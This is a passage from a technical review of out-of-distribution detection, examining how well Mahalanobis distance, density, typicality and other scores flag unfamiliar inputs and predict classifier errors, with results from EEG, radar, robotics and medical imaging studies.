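3. Compute the Mahalanobis distance within those directions, and multiply it by the squared length of the part of the vector outside them.

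PRISM had an average AUROC of 0.939 across photographs, medical images and industrial images, compared with 0.891 for the best competing method, a Mahalanobis distance at one layer. About three quarters of the gain came from medical images, where the AUROC rose from 0.841 to 0.949. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the two methods were practically equal, at about 0.90.

PRISM makes the choice of a single layer less important, but the weighting still matters. On medical images, the part outside the 512 directions did better alone (0.957) than the distance within them (0.914). On ImageNet the order was reversed, with 0.764 for the part outside and 0.899 for the distance within.

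### Irrelevant directions

Within a single layer, chance variation along directions unrelated to the abnormality can hide it, as Ren and colleagues found with CIFAR images. Suppose a layer has 2,048 independent, normally distributed directions, and a broken rib shifts an X-ray by five standard deviations along one of them. This adds 25 to its squared distance on average, but the squared distances of ordinary X-rays have a standard deviation of 64, so the AUROC is only about 0.61. With 32 directions, including the affected one, the standard deviation would be 8 and the AUROC about 0.95.

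Li and colleagues measured the effect in four networks trained on ImageNet. They pooled the feature vectors of familiar images and outliers, found the directions along which the pooled vectors varied most, and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever number gave the highest AUROC. Pooling favours directions that separate the two groups. For example, if two equally large groups each have a variance of 1 along a direction and means 4 apart, the pooled variance is 5.

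Using only these directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. In the two vision transformers, irrelevant directions explained almost the whole gap between the Mahalanobis distance and a linear classifier trained on labelled outliers. Contrary to premise 3, the features contained useful information that the standard metric did not use.

But the useful directions differed between sets of outliers. In one of the transformers, 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of its photographs but considerably worsened detection of textures and of iNaturalist's plants and animals. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are designed to discount irrelevant directions using only familiar data, but on ImageNet-OOD they either barely improved the transformers' detection or made it worse.

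A proof in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang and Xiao, 2026) implies that no change to the ranking of inputs is safe for every kind of outlier. Suppose one score puts image *a* farther away than image *b*, and a second score does the reverse. If all outliers are like *a* and all familiar images are like *b*, the first score has an AUROC of 1 and the second has 0. Swapping the roles of *a* and *b* also swaps these values.

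Such extreme cases rarely occur in practice, and the proof doesn't show that all scores are equally good. Wang and Xiao also found a less artificial example, a rule that moves each feature vector towards the familiar classes before scoring it. The rule raised the AUROC on held-out validation data but consistently lowered it on the benchmarks they transferred the rule to.

### Outliers that lie closer than ordinary data

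A distance score can even rank outliers the wrong way round. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) worked with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They trained one network to recognise abnormal recordings and another to distinguish dementia, mild cognitive impairment and normal cognition. They made outliers by altering test recordings in ways that could happen by accident, such as mixing up the electrodes or using the wrong filter.

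In the dementia network, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.925 for detecting a change in the electrode against which voltages are measured. But a high-pass filter, which removes slow waves, tended to move recordings closer to the training data. The AUROC was 0.263 when the filter removed waves below 2 Hz (two cycles per second) and 0.153 when it removed those below 8 Hz. With the 8 Hz filter, the filtered recording was closer to the training data than the ordinary one in about 85% of pairs. The network for abnormal recordings showed the same pattern, with AUROCs of 0.348 and 0.285.

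Bomatter and Gouk don't explain the reversal, but a simple mechanism could produce it. The distance is smallest at the mean, and when there are many features, hardly any ordinary input is near the mean on all of them. With 64 independent, normally distributed features, for example, ordinary recordings have an average squared distance of 64. If filtering moved every feature 10% closer to its mean, the average would fall to about 52 and the AUROC would be about 0.20. Filtering might have this effect if slow waves account for much of the variation between recordings, since removing them would make recordings more alike.

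Reversing the score would turn the AUROC of 0.153 into 0.847, but it would also turn 0.925 into 0.075. A monitor could instead flag both unusually large and unusually small distances, but it would raise more false alarms at the same thresholds and still miss any outlier at an ordinary distance.

### Probability density instead of distance

Some researchers argue that distance is only a crude substitute for probability, and that a monitor should flag inputs with a low probability density under the training data's distribution. A generative model, a network trained to represent that distribution, can estimate the density. It needs no class labels, so its training doesn't favour features that separate the classes.

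The difficulty is that density depends on how the engineer measures the data. Density is probability per unit of the measured quantity. If y = g(x) is another way of recording x, a small interval must contain the same probability either way, which gives

p_Y(y) = p_X(x) / |g′(x)|

Suppose the brightness x of one spot on an X-ray has the density e^(−x). An image with x = 0.1 has a density of 0.90 and one with x = 1 has a density of 0.37, so the brighter image looks more unusual. If an engineer records the logarithm of the brightness instead, the density is divided by the logarithm's derivative, 1/x, and becomes x·e^(−x). The darker image now has a density of 0.09 and the brighter one 0.37, so the darker image looks more unusual, even though the images and their probabilities haven't changed.

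Li and colleagues point out that the ratio q(x)/p(x), where p is the density of familiar inputs and q the density of outliers, does not have this problem. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor |g′(x)|, which cancels. The ratio also ranks inputs by how likely they are to be outliers, but calculating it requires knowing q.

In their example, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and outliers follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Under the correct model of the familiar data, an input at −2 has a density of 0.05 and an input at 1 has a density of 0.24, so a density monitor finds −2 more suspicious. The ratio works out as

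q(x)/p(x) = e^(2x − 2)

It is 0.002 at −2 and 1 at 1. The input at −2 is rare, but it almost certainly belongs to the familiar data. The input at 1 could equally well have come from either group.

Scoring by density under the correct model gives an AUROC of about 0.86. If the model's mean is wrongly set to −2, the AUROC rises to about 0.92, because the model then scores inputs as more abnormal the farther to the right they lie, which is where the outliers are. The best mean for detection is minus infinity, even though the model would then fit the familiar data infinitely badly. If the outliers were centred on −2 instead, the model with its mean at −2 would do much worse than the correct one.

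Density gives the best possible ranking in some cases. If half the outliers were centred on −2 and half on 2, the ratio would rise with distance from 0 and the density under the correct model would fall, so both would give the same ranking. The rankings also agree if outliers are spread evenly, because q is then constant. But outliers spread evenly over brightness are not spread evenly over its logarithm, so an engineer who uses density makes an assumption about the outliers by choosing the coordinates.

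Li and colleagues observed the same conflict in real features. The Mahalanobis distance corresponds to a generative model with one Gaussian per class. They fitted this model to ImageNet features from a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced its covariance matrix with one that has equal variance in every direction. As they did so, the model's fit to familiar images steadily worsened, while its detection of ImageNet-OOD photographs improved.

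### Generative models in practice

Generative models offer other scores besides density. Bomatter and Gouk compared several scores on their EEG recordings. The table gives AUROCs for the dementia data. The Mahalanobis distance and the energy score come from the classifier, and the other three scores come from a generative model.

| Change to the recording | Mahalanobis | Energy | Density | Typicality | SITN |
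|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes shuffled | 0.799 | 0.483 | 0.879 | 0.819 | 0.968 |
| Different reference electrode | 0.925 | 0.230 | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.997 |
| Waves above 15 Hz removed | 0.519 | 0.564 | 0.007 | 0.989 | 0.994 |
| Waves below 2 Hz removed | 0.263 | 0.640 | 0.455 | 0.507 | 0.606 |
| Waves below 8 Hz removed | 0.153 | 0.792 | 0.291 | 0.589 | 0.899 |

Detection by density failed almost completely when the filter removed fast waves, because the model gave the smoothed recordings a higher density than ordinary ones. Completely flat recordings, which might come from a disconnected electrode, had some of the highest densities. In a test with recordings smoothed by a mismatched sampling rate, more training data made detection by density worse.

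Typicality addresses this by comparing an input's log density with the average for familiar data and flagging differences in either direction. For 64 independent features with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is highest at the origin, but ordinary points lie about 8 units away. A typicality test would therefore flag a point at the origin, which would count as the most normal point if judged by density alone.

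Li and colleagues object that the choice of what to compare is again arbitrary. A point with all 64 features equal to 1 is 8 units from the origin, so its density is typical. But the average of its features is 1, eight standard deviations from the expected value of 0.

SITN runs the generative model backwards to turn a recording into noise, then checks whether the result looks like the random noise used in training. It had the highest AUROC in four of the five rows. Bomatter and Gouk helped to develop SITN, so an independent comparison would be useful. Even so, the results show that the failure of density doesn't rule out generative models, though their success still depends on the score and the outliers. Li and colleagues tested a large image generator trained on ImageNet, using its error in removing added noise as the score. The generator did reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed on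 textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately despite never having trained on them.

All the outliers in the EEG table are altered recordings, so the high AUROCs don't show that SITN can detect disease. In an exploratory test, Bomatter and Gouk applied the generative model trained on the dementia data to recordings from the other collection, which neurologists had labelled normal or abnormal. SITN tended to give the abnormal recordings somewhat higher scores, but the two groups' scores overlapped heavily.

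## Far from the training data is not the same as wrongly classified

A monitor could detect every unfamiliar input and still be a poor guide to the network's mistakes. In practice, the network can classify an input rightly or wrongly whether it is near the training data or far from it. This contradicts premise 4, that the inputs that score as far are the ones the network gets wrong. The examples in the table come from Guérin and colleagues, who used a ResNet-34 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

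| | The network is right | The network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Near** | An ordinary photograph of a cat, classified as a cat | An ordinary photograph of a frog, classified as something else |
| **Far** | The same cat at four times the brightness, still classified as a cat | A photograph of a dinosaur, for which the network has no class |

If premise 4 were exactly true, neither the misclassified frog nor the correctly classified bright cat would exist. The frog is the more dangerous case because the monitor lets the error through. When the monitor rejects the cat, the user loses a correct answer.

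The network classified 93.7% of the ordinary test photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 80.4% when the brightness doubled, 55.2% when it tripled and 37.9% when it quadrupled. There is no obvious brightness at which the photographs become outliers. A monitor that rejected every photograph at double brightness would discard about four correct answers for each error it caught. At four times the brightness, it would discard about three correct answers for every five errors.

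### Judging monitors by the errors they catch

Guérin and colleagues regard outlier detection as only a stand-in for detecting errors, and they consider this stand-in unnecessary when the test images have labels. Different networks also misclassify different images, even though the same images are outliers for all of them.

To test how well outlier detection stands in for error detection, they used three collections of small images as familiar data and paired each with nine sets of outliers. Three sets contained unseen classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial examples. Testing two network designs on each pairing gave 54 scenarios. They first simulated a perfect outlier detector, using the known origin of each image, and counted how many of the network's errors it would catch.

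In most scenarios with unseen classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors, and every error it missed was on a familiar image. It missed more errors with altered images and adversarial examples, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

The share of errors that an outlier detector catches depends heavily on how common outliers are. Suppose a network misclassifies 6.3% of familiar images, as the ResNet-34 did, and half of 10,000 inputs come from unseen classes. The network misclassifies all 5,000 inputs from unseen classes and 315 of the familiar ones, so a perfect outlier detector catches 94% of the errors. If only 1% of the inputs come from unseen classes, the network makes 100 errors on them and about 624 on familiar images, so the same detector catches 14%.

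Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, two based on features and four on the network's output. The results depended on whether the monitors were judged on catching outliers or errors. For example, a bounding-box monitor clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way at catching outliers. A benchmark of outliers can therefore lead an engineer to choose the wrong monitor.

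Their argument also affects which training images a monitor should be fitted to. The ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a monitor fitted to all 50,000 treats images like those 127 as safe. Leaving out misclassified training images let a simple bounding-box monitor catch an average of 77% of errors, up from 75%, while the share of its alarms that were justified stayed at about 68%.

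These experiments used only small images, and for five of the six monitors the researchers chose thresholds using the test labels, which a designer would not have. Averly and Chao make the same argument with ImageNet classifiers in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. In their scheme, a monitor should accept an altered image if the deployed network classifies it correctly and reject it otherwise. They found that the highest softmax probability often detected errors on familiar and altered images better than newer scores did. No single score was best at detecting both these errors and unseen classes.

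Both papers count every image of an unseen class as an error, which is too strict for a network that answers a yes-or-no question.

### Radar images that are far away but correctly classified

In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) measured distances and errors on the same images. They trained networks to recognise ten kinds of target in simulated radar images. Adding heavy random noise to each image during training made the networks much better at recognising real radar images. Their outlier monitor used the distance to the nearest training vector, with the threshold set so that about 99% of the noisy reference images passed.

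The table gives results for four of the networks. The simulated images don't have the added noise, and 806 of the 1,345 are the originals that the researchers used to make the training images. The measured images come from a real radar.

| Network | Simulated: flagged | Accuracy if flagged | Accuracy if accepted | Measured: flagged | Accuracy if flagged | Accuracy if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
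| A | 66.2% | 98.2% | 98.9% | 30.2% | 52.2% | 76.3% |
| B | 92.0% | 91.7% | 83.2% | 30.3% | 68.6% | 84.7% |
| C | 48.3% | 98.3% | 99.9% | 15.8% | 72.3% | 82.8% |
| D | 90.6% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 32.1% | 77.8% | 91.7% |

On the simulated images, the alarms gave almost no information about which images the network misclassified. With network B, the monitor flagged 1,238 of the 1,345 images, and the network classified 91.7% of the flagged images correctly. It was right less often about the 107 images that the monitor accepted. The clean images were far from the training data because they lacked noise, but this did not make them harder to classify.

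All four networks were less accurate on the measured images that were flagged, which gives premise 4 some support. But they still classified most of the flagged images correctly, and the alarms caught only 23% to 56% of the errors, depending on the network.

On a smaller set of 114 radar images, taken from a much steeper angle, the alarm rate was a poor guide to accuracy. The monitor flagged 100 images with network A and 109 with network D, but network A classified only 25% of its flagged images correctly, while network D classified about 80% of its own correctly. Across all 50 networks that Rainey and colleagues trained, networks with fewer alarms were significantly more accurate only on the measured images, and the correlation there was weak (0.36).

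### Rulers in skin images and annotations in ultrasound

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, compared outlier detection with error detection on medical images. They trained networks to distinguish moles from other skin lesions, and to sort breast ultrasound images into normal, benign and malignant. The outliers were 250 skin images with a ruler in them and 228 ultrasound images with annotations on them. Another 1,403 skin images and 552 ultrasound images had no such artefacts. The networks were trained on 90% of these, and the other 10% served as familiar test images.

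The researchers tested 16 scores, trained each network five times and averaged the results. The table compares the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance and the highest softmax probability, separately for detecting the artefact and for detecting the network's errors.

| Images and network | Artefact, Mahalanobis | Artefact, softmax | Errors, Mahalanobis | Errors, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet18 | 0.769 | 0.493 | 0.621 | 0.640 |
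| Skin, VGG16 | 0.725 | 0.519 | 0.578 | 0.620 |
| Breast, ResNet18 | 0.771 | 0.558 | 0.527 | 0.663 |
| Breast, VGG16 | 0.725 | 0.524 | 0.522 | 0.624 |

The distance was much better than the softmax probability at detecting artefacts, but worse at detecting errors. On the ultrasound images, it was little better than chance at identifying wrong diagnoses. The other three feature-based scores did no better, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.54, while all but one of the output-based scores reached 0.62 to 0.71.

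Anthony and Kamnitsas computed the distance at an early layer, where rulers are easiest to detect. This choice could have made the distance worse at detecting errors. They say the pattern was the same at every layer, but do not show those results.

The samples are small. If the ResNet18 misdiagnosed 30% of the roughly 280 ultrasound test images, an AUROC of 0.65 would have a margin of error of about 0.07. The difference of 0.136 between the two scores on these images is probably real, but the difference of 0.019 on the skin images could easily be due to chance. Repeating the training five times does not reduce this uncertainty, because the set of images with artefacts stays the same.

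Annotations are also more closely related to the diagnosis than rulers are. About 41% of the skin images show something other than a mole, whether or not they include a ruler. But 97% of the annotated ultrasound images show a lesion, compared with 77% of the others, presumably because people annotate scans when there is something to mark. The networks may therefore make more or fewer errors on annotated images because more of these images show lesions, rather than because of the annotations themselves.

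### Right for the wrong reason

To find out how the artefacts affected the diagnoses, Anthony and Kamnitsas removed them by hand from all 478 images. They outlined each ruler or annotation, covered it with pixels from elsewhere in the same image and smoothed the edges. They avoided image generators, which might have added new artefacts or changed the correct diagnosis. They could then compare each network's answers with and without the artefact.

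The network diagnosed some images correctly only with the artefact, and others only without it. It could also be as confident on images with an artefact as on ordinary images, which explains why the softmax probability detected rulers so poorly. One possible reason is that artefacts such as ruler marks resemble intensity patterns that the network learned to associate with a disease during training.

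Judging monitors only by errors can hide a network's reliance on artefacts. When Anthony and Kamnitsas rejected the least confident predictions, the remaining ones were more accurate. But among the remaining images with artefacts, a larger share than before were classified correctly only because of the artefact. These count as successes in a test of failure detection, although the network could start to fail if a clinic used different rulers or placed them differently.

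The objection shows that accuracy on a test set can overstate how trustworthy a network is. But it does not support premise 4, because distance cannot identify these lucky answers either. A distance score may flag an image with a ruler whether or not the ruler affected the diagnosis. Comparing the network's diagnoses with and without the ruler reveals whether it did, but only after someone has noticed the ruler and removed it from the image.

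### Combining distance and confidence

Distance and confidence can complement each other because they depend on different properties of a feature vector. Suppose a network has two features and two equally common classes, whose training vectors form round clusters centred on (−2, 0) and (2, 0) with a standard deviation of 1. A distance threshold would miss a new input at (0.2, 0), which is only 1.8 standard deviations from the nearer centre. A confidence threshold would catch it, because it lies almost midway between the classes and the correct probability for the nearer one is only 0.69. The reverse is true of an input at (2, 10), which is ten standard deviations from the nearest centre but gets a probability of more than 0.999 from a softmax layer fitted to these clusters.

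Anthony and Kamnitsas tested two filters in sequence with the VGG16 network. The first removed images that the Mahalanobis distance marked as unfamiliar, and the second removed those with a low softmax probability. Used alone, the distance filter reduced the share of images with artefacts, but the remaining diagnoses could be less accurate than before, even for images without artefacts. The softmax filter alone improved accuracy but hardly reduced the share of images with artefacts. With both filters, the remaining predictions were more accurate and fewer of them depended on artefacts.

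The drawback was that the system dismissed more predictions. Anthony and Kamnitsas set each threshold at the 75th percentile of the scores on familiar images. If this means that each filter accepts 75% of those images, the two together accept between 50% and 75%. If the scores are also independent, they accept about 56%, and a clinic would have to review about 44% of its ordinary images by hand, instead of 25% with one filter.

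The larger number of rejections also makes the benefit harder to judge. A stricter confidence threshold would usually improve accuracy too, so a fair comparison would have each system reject the same number of images. The reduction in artefacts is more convincing, since confidence detected hardly any of them.

Combined scores are less reliable as detectors of outliers in general. Li and colleagues put the Mahalanobis distance and the highest softmax probability on a common scale and added them. For some ImageNet classifiers, the sum detected photographs of textures better than either score alone. It had no clear advantage for iNaturalist's plants and animals or for ImageNet-OOD.

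### Distance as a guide to overall accuracy

The best evidence for premise 4 comes from a different task, estimating a network's overall accuracy on a set of new, unlabeled images. A common method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar images below it equals the network's error rate on those images. It then counts every new image above the threshold as correctly classified. When the inputs change, this method tends to overestimate accuracy, because networks can be confident about images unlike any in their training data.

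Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, added a distance check:

1. Find the 25 training vectors nearest to each new image and average their distances.
2. Compare this average with a threshold that 99% of familiar validation images pass. In the best version, each class has its own threshold.
3. Count the image as correct only if it passes both the distance check and the confidence threshold.

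They tested the method on 13 tasks, including recognising tumours in tissue, identifying animals and classifying satellite images, with 18 to 259 networks per task. It reduced the error in the estimated accuracy by a median of 27% compared with the best earlier method. In one test, networks trained on black-and-white handwritten digits had to read house numbers. The confidence method misjudged their accuracy by an average of 49.5 percentage points, and the distance check reduced this to 16.0. The check also improved estimates based on how often two networks agree.

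These results show that errors are more common among distant images than confidence alone suggests, but not that every distant image is misclassified. Suppose the network is right about 800 of 1,000 new images, and the confidence method counts 900 as correct. If 150 of those 900 are far from the training data, the distance check lowers the estimate from 90% to 75%. The estimate is then off by 5 points instead of 10, even if the network classified 50 of the 150 distant images correctly. But a monitor that rejected all 150 would discard those 50 correct answers.

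Roschewitz and Glocker acknowledge that their method can be too pessimistic after a very large change, because it counts all distant images as wrongly classified. It also needs a representative set of familiar images. In the animal identification task, some classes were missing from the validation set, and the version with a threshold for each class made the estimates worse (an average error of 9.1 points instead of 7.2).

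### Failures in robot tasks

Distance also gives useful warnings of failure in robots. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a sequence of movements. One detector measures the Mahalanobis distance between the model's last-layer features at each step and those from its training data. A second detector compares successive plans, since the robot carries out only the first part of each planned sequence before making a new one. If the new plan repeatedly disagrees with the unused part of the old one, the robot is probably failing.

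The researchers tested two models on six real tasks, with about 80 attempts per model on each task. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if a detector catches most failures with few false alarms. Random guessing would score about the same as the share of attempts that fail, so results from different tasks are not directly comparable. Using the distance as the detector gave scores between 0.58 and 1.00.

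Seligmann and colleagues conclude that only the combination of both detectors is reliable across tasks, but their figures only partly support this. Averaged over the twelve pairs of model and task, the area was 0.82 for distance, 0.89 for consistency between plans and 0.86 for the combination. The main reason to include distance is that it often warns earlier, because it does not have to wait for plans to disagree repeatedly. It also did well when the robot kept retrying the same action or made a default movement that did not fit the scene, both of which can produce consistent plans.

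Premise 4 may be more plausible for robots than for image classifiers, because a robot's mistakes change what it sees next. If the training data mostly show successful attempts, a robot that has knocked over a cup faces a scene those data hardly cover. The large distance may then be a result of the failure rather than an early sign of it. Seligmann and colleagues also warn that an unfamiliar state does not always lead to failure, and that their system can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instructions.

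### Generalising to changed inputs or flagging them

Engineers usually want a network to keep working when the lighting or the scanner changes. If they succeed, an alarm meant to catch errors is a false alarm when it responds to such a change. In the brightness example, the network misclassified 45% of the photographs at triple brightness. If a better network misclassified only 5% of the same photographs, 95% of the alarms on them would be rejections of correct answers.

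Training a network to detect outliers can also make it worse at handling changed inputs. One such method is outlier exposure, which shows the network sample outliers during training and teaches it to be uncertain about them. It minimises

(average loss on training images) + α · (average loss on sample outliers)

The loss for a training image is small if the network gives the correct class a high probability. The loss for a sample outlier is smallest if the network gives every class the same probability, or 10% each with ten classes. The weight α controls how much the outliers count toward the total loss.

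Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 normally and another with outlier exposure, with α set to 0.5. Outlier exposure improved the detection of most sets of unseen classes, though not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the sample outliers. But it reduced accuracy under covariate shift by over 10%. The shifted images included CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, and photographs of the same classes from other collections. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell.

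A likely explanation is that the changed images share features with the sample outliers. A network that learns to be uncertain when it detects those features may become uncertain about a blurred dog as well as an unknown object. Uncertainty alone would not reduce accuracy if "dog" remained the most probable class, but the most probable class often changed. The experiment used one network design and one set of sample outliers, so the loss of accuracy may differ with other designs or outliers.

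Li and colleagues conclude that engineers should decide whether a network should handle a change or flag it. A distance monitor that leaves the classifier untouched avoids the loss of accuracy, but it will keep flagging changes that the network handles well, as it did with the clean radar images. Roschewitz and Glocker suggest a remedy for their own method that could also work for a monitor. Once engineers have confirmed that the network performs well on the new kind of input, they can add examples of it to the data used to set the threshold. The remedy requires correct labels for a sample of the new inputs.

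## Medical imaging: scanners, artefacts and small lesions

A distance score produces the same kind of number for a scan of the wrong organ, a blurred scan and a scan showing an unknown disease, but the doctor who receives the alarm has to respond differently to each. The first should go back to the sender, the second may need repeating, and the third calls for a specialist.

Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, list seven ways a clinical image can differ from the training data: the modality (the imaging technique, such as CT or MRI), the body area, the view, the image quality, the hospital's procedure for taking and processing images, the disease or organ shown, and the group of patients. A clinic can usefully sort these differences into six kinds: a wrong body part or modality, a new scanner or protocol, an artefact, a new patient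 group, an unseen disease, and a lesion so small that it barely changes the image.

Hong and colleagues also distinguish outlier detection from pathology detection, which is a medical task in its own right. An outlier detector checks whether an image is suitable for a network that has some other task. By that standard, the emphysema monitor may accept an X-ray that shows a broken rib, provided that the network still assesses emphysema correctly.

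### OpenMIBOOD and MaRS

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) introduces three benchmarks built from 14 sets of real medical images and compares 24 outlier scores that require no retraining. In one benchmark, a network looks for dividing cells in microscope images of tumours. In another, it identifies surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations, where smoke from heated tissue sometimes obscures the view. The third uses brain MRI scans of healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease. Its outliers include scans from a different scanner, brains with strokes or tumours, and MRI scans of the heart and abdomen.

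The researchers defined outliers by the source of the images and the errors they expected. The brain benchmark includes CT scans of the same people, with the same diagnoses. Gutbrod and colleagues class these scans as near outliers because brain shrinkage is harder to see on CT, so they expect the classifier to be unreliable. This assumes premise 4 instead of testing it. In the microscope benchmark, cells from other cancers and from dogs also count as near outliers, although the network may still recognise a dividing cell in a dog's tumour.

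Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that the scores that work best on everyday photographs are likely to be poor choices for medical images. *MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) compares scores on the microscope benchmark, chest X-rays and close-up images of skin. It uses features from a general image network without training the network further on medical images. The table shows AUROCs for six of the nine scores.

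| Score | New scanner | Other cancers and species | Unrelated cell images | Children's chest X-rays | Unseen skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| ViM | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| k-nearest-neighbour | 0.91 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 0.93 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Autoencoder, straight-line error | 0.86 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
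| MaRS | 0.93 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |

ViM beat the plain Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet, but here it was no better than chance at detecting a new scanner. This may be partly because ViM, like the softmax probability, depends on an output layer, which Di Salvo and colleagues had to add to the general network.

MaRS measures distance on reconstruction errors. Its autoencoder compresses and rebuilds feature vectors, whereas SMIRK's does this with images. For a new vector z with the rebuilt copy ẑ, the error is r = z − ẑ, and the score is

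rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the errors on familiar images. This is the Mahalanobis distance applied to the errors. Unlike the straight-line length of r, it gives more weight to errors in directions where the autoencoder usually rebuilds familiar images accurately.

This reweighting raised the autoencoder's average AUROC from 0.816 to 0.860. The improvement over the normalised Mahalanobis distance, which averaged 0.853, is much less certain. MaRS was better in three of the five tests and very slightly worse in the other two. Di Salvo and colleagues report a statistically significant difference, but they repeated each test three times with different random seeds and counted the repeats as separate pairs. With only five independent pairs, a two-sided version of their significance test could not reach the usual 5% level even if MaRS had won all five. A more practical advantage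 of MaRS is that it needs no class labels.

### Which alarms help a clinic

Distance works best when the image is entirely the wrong kind. All the distance scores in the table separated the tumour cells almost perfectly from cervical and breast cells prepared with other stains. An alarm is useful here because the network's answer would be meaningless, and staff can correct the mistake by sending the right image. A simpler check of the image file may catch the same mistake, since the file usually records how the image was taken.

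Images from new scanners are also easy to detect, but flagging them is useful only if the network does worse on them. In *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026) trained networks to outline the prostate on MRI scans from one hospital and tested them on scans from five others. They measured accuracy by the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the network's outline and the correct one, divided by the sum of their sizes. A score of 100% means the two outlines are identical.

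The average was 93% at the original hospital, which used a coil on the body's surface and a 3-tesla magnet. Two of the other hospitals used nominally the same equipment as each other, a coil inside the rectum and a 1.5-tesla magnet, but the average was 4 points lower at one (89%) and 30 points lower at the other (63%). An alarm on such scans is a good reason to check the network against a sample of correct outlines before using it at the new hospital. Once the network has passed that check, repeating the alarm for every patient creates work and provides no new information.

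Artefacts vary more. Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection*, plotted the features of liver scans and found 26 training scans far from the rest, which a physician judged to be of poor quality. They also describe an earlier liver network that did badly on two test images, one showing fluid in the abdomen and the other a stent. The training data contained neither. Staff can repeat a blurred scan, but they can't remove a stent, so an alarm about a stent is mainly useful as a warning to check the result. Detection also depends on the setup. For instance, distances from the last hidden layer were barely better than guessing at detecting pacemakers on chest X-rays.

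The table's figures for new patient groups may overstate performance. The normalised Mahalanobis distance detected children's chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.93, but the children's and adults' images came from different collections, so the monitor may have responded partly to the equipment. Within a single collection, Anthony and Kamnitsas found that distances computed from the last hidden layer hardly detected patients of a sex absent from the training data. When such an alarm works, it indicates that the network has not been tested on similar patients, not that the patient is ill.

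Distance-based detection does worst on diseases absent from the training data, where an alarm could help most. In *MaRS*, the familiar skin images showed lesions that do not arise from pigment cells, and the outliers showed lesions that do. The best AUROC for telling the two groups apart was 0.59. Even perfect detection would have flagged harmless moles along with melanomas, because both arise from pigment cells.

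Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested a case close to the broken-rib example. They trained a network to tell an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, then used 7,200 real X-rays labelled with fractures as outliers. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.580, compared with 0.678 for the highest softmax probability. In a second test, with a network trained on a different pair of conditions and with fractures and pneumonia as outliers, the Mahalanobis distance scored only 0.526. It had scored 0.984 when the training images were CIFAR-10 photographs and the outliers were house numbers.

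In a plot of the features, the fractures overlapped heavily with the familiar classes. But the networks must have retained some information about them, because a score called ODIN reached 0.841 and 0.862 with the same networks. ODIN changes each image slightly to raise the network's confidence, then uses the new confidence as the score. It may have detected the fractures or other differences in X-rays of injured patients. But in the comparison in *MaRS*, ODIN did no better than the softmax probability on chest X-rays and no better than guessing on images from a new scanner.

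### How averaging hides a small lesion

Subtle lesions are also hard to detect because most monitors compute one distance for the whole image. A ResNet-50 averages each feature over a 7 by 7 grid of positions to produce the feature vector. If a small lung nodule raises a feature by 5 standard deviations at one position, that position stands out clearly, but the average over all 49 positions rises by only 5/49, or about 0.10 standard deviations.

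The average also varies less than a single position. If positions vary independently, its standard deviation is 1/√49, or about 0.14, so the nodule moves the average by about 0.7 standard deviations. Many healthy scans deviate by more than that. In real images, neighbouring positions tend to rise and fall together, which makes the average vary more. If every pair of positions had a correlation of 0.5, the average's standard deviation would be about 0.71, and the nodule would move it by only 0.14 standard deviations.

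A monitor could use the largest value on the grid instead of the average. The table compares the two for this one feature, assuming that the values at different positions are independent and normally distributed, and that the threshold flags 5% of ordinary images.

| Change in the image | Flagged using the average | Flagged using the largest value |
|---|---|---|
| Rise of 5 standard deviations at one position | 18% | 97% |
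| Rise of 0.5 standard deviations at every position | 97% | 22% |

The second row could represent a new scanner that makes the whole image slightly brighter. Averaging therefore makes a monitor sensitive to faint changes across the whole image, which are often harmless, and insensitive to strong changes in one place, including many early tumours.

The example exaggerates the difficulty in one respect. Each position in a ResNet-50 draws on a wide area of the image, so a nodule usually affects several neighbouring positions. If a nodule raised four positions by 5 standard deviations each, the average would rise by about 2.9 of its own standard deviations, and the monitor would flag about 89% of such images. Nodules that affect many features at once would also be easier to detect.

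### Unknown lesions in mouse liver

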